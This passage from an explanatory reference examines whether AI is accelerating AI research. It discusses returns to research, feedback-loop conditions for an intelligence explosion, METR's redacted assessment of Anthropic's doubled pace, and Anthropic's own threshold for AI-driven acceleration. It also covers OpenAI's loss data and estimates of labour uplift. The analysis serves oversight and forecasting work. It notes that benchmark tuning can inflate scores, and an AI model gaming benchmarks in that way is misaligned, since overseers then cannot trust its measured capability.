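| Linear programming | 1.1 | none given | Forethought |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but most of the ranges include one. Estimates from other areas vary too widely to settle the question. An earlier report by Davidson put the returns for computing hardware at about seven, while Erdil and colleagues get about 0.25 for productivity in the whole American economy.

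Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast efficiency has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 2.5-fold a year, for the initial training of large models, to tenfold a year, when every part of building a model is counted. If research effort triples each year, these imply returns of 0.8 and 2.1, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, more than knowing everything else in the calculation would.

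Research effort is also hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues ask whether the effort behind better chess programs means the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the smaller group usually grows much faster, so counting only that group makes the returns to research look lower. Leaving out a growing input, such as the computing power used in experiments, makes the returns look higher, because progress that the extra computing power made possible is attributed to people.

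Longer records don't necessarily help. Erdil and colleagues re-examined data on American productivity and research from 1948 to 2014 and found that the two series rose almost together, with a correlation of 0.974. For estimating λ and β separately, the 66 years of data therefore provided only about as much information as three independent observations. The ratio is easier to estimate if research effort affects productivity at all, but the data could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean it has no effect. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes more researchers raised American productivity must have other reasons for believing it.

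Most estimates also concern the computing power needed to train a model, while the argument about AI labour depends on the power needed to run one. Tadepalli tries to measure the latter by tracking how quickly models have come to need less computing power to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The data cover only a few models over a short period, so Tadepalli averages the result with three estimates based on training.

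Every historical estimate also comes from a time when computing power was growing, so researchers could look for easy improvements at each new scale. With a fixed supply of chips, they might run out of easy improvements sooner. Forethought's best guess for the returns was 1 to 4, after allowing for new abilities and for gains from better use of finished models. It lowered this to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed chips. Both adjustments are rough judgements, and the final range is consistent with either a slowdown or an explosion.

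### Full automation is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary

In the Jones model, if the returns to research are too low, machines that design better machines don't lead to the explosion Good predicted. With returns of 0.7, each doubling would take 35 per cent longer than the last, even if AI did all the research better than people could and every generation designed a better one.

In principle, progress can also cross the threshold before full automation, because the three-factor condition can hold while people are still involved. Burtsev makes the same point about the reproduction number, which can exceed one at any level of capability if people check and use AI's contributions efficiently enough.

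Tadepalli shows how research could keep speeding up even if a fixed staff always has to do some of the work. Suppose research needs many tasks in fixed proportions. If people have to do 10 per cent of the work and AI labour is plentiful, the same staff can support ten times as much research as they could alone. If their share falls to 1 per cent, they can support a hundred times as much. The limit on research keeps rising as long as the human share keeps shrinking, even if that share never reaches zero.

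In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating by itself only if AI improves quickly enough in two ways. It has to learn to do more of the tasks and produce more work per chip on the tasks it can already do. If AI only became more efficient, the tasks still done by humans would become the bottleneck, and if it only learned new tasks, a fixed amount of AI labour would be spread over more and more of them. Each kind of improvement has its own returns to research, and both returns have to exceed one.

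To estimate how fast the human share shrinks, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and assumes that research tasks vary in length in roughly the same way as METR's test tasks. Each doubling of the length AI can handle then automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. The estimated returns are 3.45 for new tasks (with a range from 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations draw on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and the model leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments.

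The result depends heavily on the human share of the work shrinking without limit. If people always had to do 5 per cent of the work, and tasks came in fixed proportions, a fixed staff could never support more than 20 times the research it could do alone. Progress could still accelerate for a while, but not indefinitely. Acceleration may therefore be able to begin without full automation, but need something very close to it to last.

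### When AI pays for more chips

The analysis so far assumes a fixed supply of chips. In practice, better AI brings in more money, which buys more chips and data, which lead to better AI. With this economic feedback loop, AI's speed-up of software research doesn't have to grow as fast for progress to keep accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of the economic loops to that of the software loop and check whether the total exceeds one. Suppose that 1 per cent more capability eventually raises a company's revenue by 0.5 per cent, that its stock of training chips grows in proportion to revenue, and that 1 per cent more chips raises capability by 0.4 per cent. This loop contributes 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. A software loop with a strength of 0.85, too weak to keep progress accelerating on its own, would then be strong enough, because the total would be 1.05. More chips for experiments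 and for running AI researchers would further reduce the software strength needed. The same calculation works for a whole economy, with output in place of revenue.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes research outside software. Better AI speeds up work in other fields, which in turn helps AI. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, with software research fully automated but only 5 per cent of research in other sectors automated, growth became infinite within six years. Real growth would not literally become infinite, but the simulation shows how much automating a small share of research in other sectors can add.

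An acceleration that needs the economic loop isn't strictly self-sustaining, because it stops if the supply of chips stops growing. It is also likely to be slower. A company can use a better algorithm in its next training run, but to use higher revenue it has to order chips and find somewhere with enough power and cooling to run them. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies already get most of their budgets from investors. Investors can shorten the delay by paying for chips before the revenue arrives, but data centres still take time to build.

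## Has AI already sped up AI research, and by how much?

AI has probably already sped up AI research, at least at Anthropic. METR judged in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before late 2025, mostly because of AI. This is the most thorough public estimate for any company, but the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times rather than twice, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence behind the estimate. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. OpenAI's record of its initial training shows much faster improvement since early 2026, while public records of algorithmic progress showed no clear change up to August.

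### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, which they mostly used to analyse data. They had scores for unreleased models but did not try those models themselves, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that they didn't ask to.

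The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On METR's chart the newer trend is about 29 points a year, which puts the older one at about 15.

METR gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis can put the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. The assumption about how task difficulty is distributed matters most. Spacing the hardest tasks further apart makes recent gains look larger, because recent models are the ones solving them. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so it's impossible to tell from the scores alone which is right.

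The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its models' scores a poor guide to its progress.

Most of the METR team settled on a speed-up factor of about 2 after considering both public and non-public evidence, but said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The estimate was higher than some specialists had expected. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

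METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. News reports tended to drop this condition. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, described the company as developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The condition matters because models can do better on tests than in ordinary work. In one of its *Notes*, from March 2026, METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard coding benchmark's tests.

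### A jump or a faster trend?

The data could also reflect a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model in a larger class than its earlier ones. Mowshowitz concedes that, from released models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. But scores for unreleased models kept climbing quickly afterwards, which is evidence against this view.

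A jump may still be part of the explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted well. This leads to a quite different forecast from a trend 1.9 times as steep with no jump. A company can't repeat a jump in model size every few months, so only the trend 1.63 times as steep would continue.

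Anthropic's estimates have risen over time. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and Mowshowitz cites a figure of about 1.7 from the documentation for a Haiku model. METR reached 1.9 partly by adding more unreleased models to the data, so some of the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 reflects better information about the same period rather than a growing speed-up.

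### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as its historical rate, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and would alone have raised the pace to about 1.8 times that rate. The same calculation gives about 1.2 times if the overall speed-up is 1.3 times, and 2.6 times if it is 3 times.

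The 80 per cent figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and both could be right about their own teams.

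AI was mostly helping researchers rather than replacing them. METR found that AI working alone could not yet produce major advances in the parts of model training that matter most, although researchers saw "signs of life". The pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled without full automation.

More computing power could also explain the acceleration. In spring 2026, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one strong result might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not sustain. METR, which had access to Anthropic's figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

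That doesn't rule out computing power for experiments as an explanation, and Tadepalli thinks it explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. Davidson thinks anyone who accepts that progress has sped up has to believe either that the feedback loop is stronger than they thought, or that inputs such as hiring and experiment compute also grew much faster.

New training methods are harder to rule out as an explanation for faster AI progress. Epoch AI found that reasoning models showed a one-off jump in performance and also improved two to three times as fast as other models. A company that started training reasoning models on a large scale could therefore double its pace of progress without any help from AI in its research.

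The blogger nostalgebraist thinks this may be what happened at Anthropic. In a comment on METR's report, posted on a running page called *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger points out that the doubling of the industry's pace in 2024 was mainly a doubling at OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old pace until late 2025, when that pace also roughly doubled. If reasoning models had sped up the whole industry in 2024 and AI researchers had then doubled the pace again, the leading models should now be improving at four times their original pace. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic each appear to have doubled their pace once, and Anthropic may simply have adopted the new method later.

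This explanation fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, since the other developers' faster period would already be in the baseline. METR partly agrees with it. In METR's view, much of the faster progress in late 2025 probably had other causes, and AI became the main cause only later. A late switch to a new training method should raise the pace once, whereas growing help from AI should keep raising it. One year of uneven releases is too short for the scores to show which happened, so the case for AI as the main cause depends heavily on what METR saw inside the company.

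Benchmark tuning could also inflate the result. Most of the AECI's benchmarks are internal, so Anthropic chooses both the tests and the training. A constant amount of tuning would raise every model's score without changing the trend, but tuning that increased after October 2025 would look like faster progress. EconoTimes lists benchmark tuning among METR's caveats, along with the possibility that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow.

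### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose when Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on what was removed. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

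Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. In a post quoted by Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is believable, because if AI has found a way to double the pace of progress, competitors would want the details, and spreading them could speed up the whole industry. The same concern makes the evidence harder to publish as it becomes more important.

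Outsiders can still check part of the result because METR published the chart of index scores, to which dprkay has fitted other trends. Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. They also can't use the estimates of algorithmic progress to narrow down the returns to research.

Publishing everything would have let other researchers try to interpret the evidence, though it might not have ended the argument. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together.

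The arrangement also gave Anthropic some control over what METR studied. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One METR team member turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

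### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of increasingly capable models, includes a threshold for what the company calls dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress in capability at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

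The threshold therefore refers to the progress speed-up, so a labour uplift of two, or even four, would not be enough to meet it. The threshold also requires only that AI is plausibly the cause of the speed-up. METR's guess of 80 per cent easily satisfies that requirement, so the dispute is mostly about whether the pace has doubled.

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but one of less than twofold. Benzinga (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems. Anthropic had also become less confident in its assessment, because models were starting to get nearly everything right on its most concrete tests.

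METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Brinsa reports that METR used the private data to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

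METR had a good point, because no available method can distinguish a speed-up of 1.97 from one of 2.03, and a reader told only "not yet by a factor of 2" might reasonably have imagined 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning.

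In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

The answer depends partly on the baseline. METR compared Anthropic with its own progress from March 2024 to October 2025. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was late to benefit from reasoning models, its progress in that period was slow compared with what OpenAI had managed without much help from AI. Measured against the industry's fastest earlier rate, Anthropic's speed-up might still be less than twofold.

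### OpenAI's training record

OpenAI has published evidence that does not depend on any benchmark. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers often express this loss as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of five is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens.

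In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of code from its own software. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of the models' perplexity. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity itself fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 14 per cent a year in the second.

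This is a very large change, in the opposite direction from what one would normally expect. Each doubling of training compute usually reduces loss by less than the last, so steady growth in compute should flatten the line.

Even so, AI has probably not made OpenAI's overall progress seven times as fast. The company's models show no matching break in trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index or on the MCI, an index that METR uses. METR offered a hypothesis to explain this in a note on December 5. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output. A finished model can work through a problem at length before answering, so a model that predicts text better will not necessarily score better if it makes poorer use of that extra work.

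The indexes may also miss some of the improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. If too few tests are still hard enough for the best models, the indexes could show an ordinary year's progress even when progress has sped up.

OpenAI may also have been making up for its own earlier delays. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong page, that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw believes OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human ideas and then used computing power it previously couldn't use well. gw estimates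 that the next big improvement came five or six months after Spud. That was enough time to scale up again, since outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months.

The timing fits well, since Spud appeared within weeks of the break that Cotra and Denain found. We can't tell from gw's account or the loss data how much AI helped with that work. But if OpenAI was mostly clearing a backlog, the line should become less steep once the backlog is gone. If it stays this steep through 2027, catching up will be a much less convincing explanation.

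Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's proposal that companies use loss to help decide when to slow down, but pointed out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. This also limits its use for measuring whether AI has sped up AI research, because the acceleration in 2024 came largely from reinforcement learning, and the trend in OpenAI's loss barely changed at the time.

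### Are public discoveries speeding up?

If AI is making researchers much faster, discoveries outside the AI companies might be speeding up too. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) gathered public records from computer security, mathematics and algorithm design, and looked for changes of pace around January 2026.

The sharpest change was in security flaws. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed six vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. Firefox's count rose from 210 to 342 over the same periods. The most serious categories and the number of flaws that attackers used grew less, so the raw counts exaggerate the practical effect. Mathematics appeared to have sped up somewhat. The number of combinatorics papers per month almost doubled between January and July, although METR warned against treating papers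 as discoveries. Researchers also used AI in 2026 to solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture. METR counted these solutions as weak evidence of acceleration.

Algorithms are the closest of the three to AI research, and METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven records it examined. Five of them appear below.

| Record | What people are trying to improve | Recent progress |
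| --- | --- | --- |
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model to a set standard | Five contributions credited to AI, a fairly small share of the total |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier to 94 per cent accuracy | An AI system cut the record by about 23 per cent |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year, with no sign of acceleration |
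| Gurobi | Speed of a program for optimisation problems | Yearly gains of 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 per cent from 2022 to 2025 |
| Matrix multiplication | Best proved limit on the number of steps for very large matrices | A fall of 0.0024 in the exponent since 2010, all through human proofs |

The nanoGPT contest is the most relevant of these, because its competitors look for better ways to train language models. Progress was slow from January to August 2025 and became steady in September, around when Anthropic's pace changed. METR thinks competitors might have been using AI without saying so, but the record is too irregular to tell.

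These results count somewhat against the view that AI has greatly sped up the search for better algorithms. METR called them a puzzle, since AI companies had announced many improvements found with their own tools. One explanation is that the companies keep their best discoveries secret. They also spend far more on AI than people who compete for public records, and they have better models. Anthropic limits how much its public models will help with building frontier language models, so outsiders may not have had the same assistance.

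Another explanation is that individual improvements sound more important than they are. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had made one of the core calculations used to train its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. A company could announce several improvements like this each month and still speed up overall progress only modestly.

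### Why code counts and surveys mislead

Measuring the labour uplift directly, by counting what researchers produce or asking how much AI helps them, is difficult. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the company's eightfold rise in daily code output "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

A more basic problem is that faster coding changes what people work on. Suppose a researcher spends eight hours coding and eight hours on everything else, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. The same work now takes nine hours instead of 16, a labour uplift of about 1.8. If the researcher keeps the same mix of work, code output also rises by a factor of 1.8. An eightfold increase in code output therefore means that people are writing a lot of code that would not have been worth their time before.

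In a May 2026 note on this kind of substitution, METR distinguishes AI's effect on people's old tasks, on their new tasks, and on the value of their work, and shows that the three can differ greatly. For example, if AI lets a researcher make charts ten times as fast, the researcher might make ten instead of one, but the tenth is unlikely to be as useful as the first. Kwa still argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure implies an uplift of more than two from coding tools alone. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

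People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are even larger. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. They voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would do equally well if it gave up its AI tools and every technical employee instead did four hours of work in each hour, with no loss of quality and no burnout. The speed-up would have to apply to meetings and thinking as well as to code. The article considers this very unlikely. People who report a fourfold gain may be thinking only of the tasks on which they use AI most.

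The staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is more formal but has similar weaknesses. METR reviewed it and found that it provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the wording and answer options were poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, the median answers put the increase in the value of their work from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and METR gave reasons to doubt even those estimates.

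Experiments should be more reliable than opinions. In a trial from February to June 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers do some of their tasks with AI tools and others without. ej88 reports in *METR Adjusts Developer Productivity Experiment Design Due to Unreliable AI Impact Data* that the developers took about 20 per cent longer with AI. Sceptics still cite the trial, but it tested tools from early 2025, well before the period when METR thinks AI sped up progress at Anthropic.

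METR started a new study in August 2025, but concluded that its data gave an unreliable signal. The developers chose which tasks to submit, and some left out tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer, quoted by METR (2026) in its February update, avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. AI helps most with such tasks, so leaving them out makes the measured benefit too small.

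The old design also assumes that a person works on one thing at a time. When a developer runs several AI agents at once, the hours spent on each task are unclear, so they are hard to compare with the hours spent without AI. METR has looked for measures that don't require people to give up their AI tools. In February 2026 its researcher Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code, a coding agent, to see whether such records could at least put an upper limit on the gain from AI.

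## How much more research does each gain in capability now produce?

Each point that Anthropic's models gain on a capability index now seems to add about 4 to 6 per cent to the company's research effort. That is probably more than a point added a year ago, but well below the roughly 15 per cent at which progress would keep accelerating by itself. Both numbers are uncertain, because the first depends on estimates of labour uplift that differ by a factor of four, and the second depends on how fast algorithms have been improving.

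### Where the 15 per cent comes from

The three-factor condition multiplies the returns to research, the response of effort to capability, and the response of capability to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues put the returns at roughly one and the response of capability at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) per unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency. The product then exceeds one if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

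Put another way, the 4.5 points that a company gains by doubling efficiency have to double its research effort. (The percentages here are logarithmic, so they can simply be added from one point to the next. Compounded in the ordinary way, 15 per cent is nearly 17.)

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition only if switching to the newer model made the company's research about 15 per cent more productive.

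Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much uplift each point had brought. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with Claude Code. Studies at the time had not established that AI made engineers faster, so the uplift started at about one, meaning no speed-up. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Dividing the natural logarithm of four by 16 gives 0.087, or about 9 per cent a point. Feedback strength would then be 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. For it to reach one, research effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

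Even 9 per cent is probably too high for that period. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain, and Redwood Research thought a literal fourfold gain very unlikely. The staff were also describing their own labour, but the condition covers all research effort, including the chips for experiments, which a better model doesn't supply. But 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, so it would not show a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than that from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

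The threshold is also uncertain. The highest estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list is a tenfold improvement a year. At that rate, the returns to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, so even the old figure of 9 per cent would exceed it.

But a tenfold yearly improvement in algorithms doesn't fit well with 6.5 points per unit. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the two together should have raised the leading score by about 25 points a year. Epoch AI measured rises of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, and warns that its scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. If tenfold better algorithms and 4.5 times the compute produce 15 points a year, each unit is worth only about 4 points, which puts the threshold at 12 per cent. The same adjustment gives 17 per cent if algorithms improve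 threefold a year and 19 per cent if they improve 2.5-fold. These adjusted thresholds are this reference's own calculations. They suggest that high returns to research would lower the threshold by less than it first appears.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

In November 2026 Cotra estimated Anthropic's labour uplift by working backwards from METR's finding that the company's progress had roughly doubled, rather than relying on how productive the staff felt.

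Cotra assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the labour uplift must be the square of that increase, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten times because ideas may have become harder to find since the acceleration began, and says that substantially more or less is plausible. Ten is close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported in October.

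The squaring step affects the result most. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, which changes the range of 4 to 9 into 3.5 to 7.4. If the exponent were only a third, the range would be 8 to 27, because Anthropic would have needed a larger increase in labour to make the same progress.

Cotra's estimate also assumes that computing power for experiments grew no faster than before. Tadepalli doubts this, because a company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If chips for experiments rose in proportion to the labour uplift, research would speed up by the same factor as labour, so an initial labour uplift of only 2.5 could make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. Tadepalli estimates that AI would then account for less than half of the acceleration, while METR guesses about 80 per cent.

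Kwa estimated the uplift in July by a different method, starting from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge each day. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the uplift is the square root of eight, or 2.8.

That result barely depends on how well coding can substitute for other research work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers would respond to faster coding by spending more of their time on other work, so AI would have to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive for them to produce eight times as much code. The time they saved would bring the uplift to 2.75. If coding substitutes well, they would spend most of the day coding, so a fivefold gain per hour would be enough, and the uplift would be 2.9.

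Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. The estimate could fall further if AI also makes code longer. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the data were very noisy. If Anthropic's code per task has lengthened by the same factor, the uplift is about two.

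Cotra's estimate is four times Kwa's. The dates explain some of the gap, since Kwa's figure is for the second quarter of 2026 and Anthropic had better models by October. Kwa also leaves out any help with work other than coding. But if coding is half the job and code output has risen eightfold, a tenfold uplift would require AI to make the other half about 12 times as productive. According to Kwa, Anthropic said in April that AI was speeding up engineering rather than research judgement. That fits an uplift of about five better than an uplift of ten.

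### Later points have helped more than earlier ones

The labour uplift does not seem to have always grown by the same percentage with each point on the index. METR's newer trend for Anthropic implies that its models gained about 30 points in the past year. If those points raised the uplift from one to ten, each raised it by about 8 per cent. Anthropic's models had gained about 24 points in the preceding 19 months, and at 8 per cent each, those points would have made its researchers about six times as productive. But AI slowed experienced developers down in METR's trial in the first half of 2025.

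Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reach the same conclusion from METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they argue that the uplift to software research must recently have been growing by a larger factor with each ECI point. They try two starting points. The first takes the staff's reports of their own uplift as accurate, which means that AI was already helping somewhat a year ago. The second assumes no meaningful automation a year ago, which makes the rise steeper because the whole gain must then have come with the most recent models.

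The size of the recent gain surprised them. They attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up at least that large by November.

One reason for the rise is that companies give better models much more work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 OpenAI announcement that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The same small improvement in a model adds more research when the model does a tenth of the work than when it does a thousandth.

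The gain per point may not keep rising, though. In August the AI Futures Project tracked the uplift minus one, which is zero when AI doesn't help. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the uplift to coding rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Part of the rise came from the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's usual trend. Correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, used five months as a central estimate.

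With growth of this kind, the percentage gain per point rises at first and then levels off. When the uplift is 1.25, AI contributes a fifth of researchers' output, so doubling its contribution raises output by 20 per cent. When the uplift is ten, AI contributes nine-tenths, so doubling its contribution raises output by 90 per cent, which is close to the limit of 100 per cent.

At 15 points a year, a five-month doubling time means one doubling about every six points. The labour gain would then level off at about 11 per cent a point, or about 16 per cent with a doubling time of 3.5 months. If labour makes up only half of research effort, these limits fall to about 6 and 8 per cent, both below the threshold. With returns of one, the feedback loop would become self-sustaining only if AI's contribution grew faster than this or labour made up a larger share of research effort.

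### The calculation with newer figures

Cunningham and colleagues finished their paper in September, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. The table repeats their calculation with later estimates, dividing the logarithm of the rise in uplift by the number of points gained. Except for the 9 per cent in the top row, the results are this reference's own calculations, and none of the people whose figures it uses has endorsed them.

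| Period | Labour uplift | Points gained | Labour gain per point | Effort gain per point | Feedback strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 to 4 | 16 | 9% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Year to November 2026 | 1 to 10 | 30 | 8% | 4% | 0.25 |
| November 2025 to May 2026 | 1 to 1.9 | 15 | 4% | 2% | 0.14 |
| May to November 2026 | 1.9 to 10 | 15 | 11% | 6% | 0.36 |

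The final uplift of ten comes from Cotra. The 30 points are two years of progress at 15 points a year, the rate Epoch AI measured after April 2024, and METR's trend on Anthropic's internal index gives almost the same number. The two indexes don't match exactly, so treating their points as equal is an approximation.

One version of Lifland and colleagues' model assumes that, as of May, AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.2. If algorithms normally supply a little over half of progress, they would have been improving 1.37 times as fast as before. Squaring that, as Cotra does, gives an uplift of 1.9.

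The effort column gives labour half the weight, which is again Cotra's assumption. Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold gain directly, without this weighting, so their feedback strength of 0.56 is twice the one in the table. Even half may be too much, since by one estimate they cite, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour gets a third of the weight, the effort gain in the latest half-year falls to less than 4 per cent.

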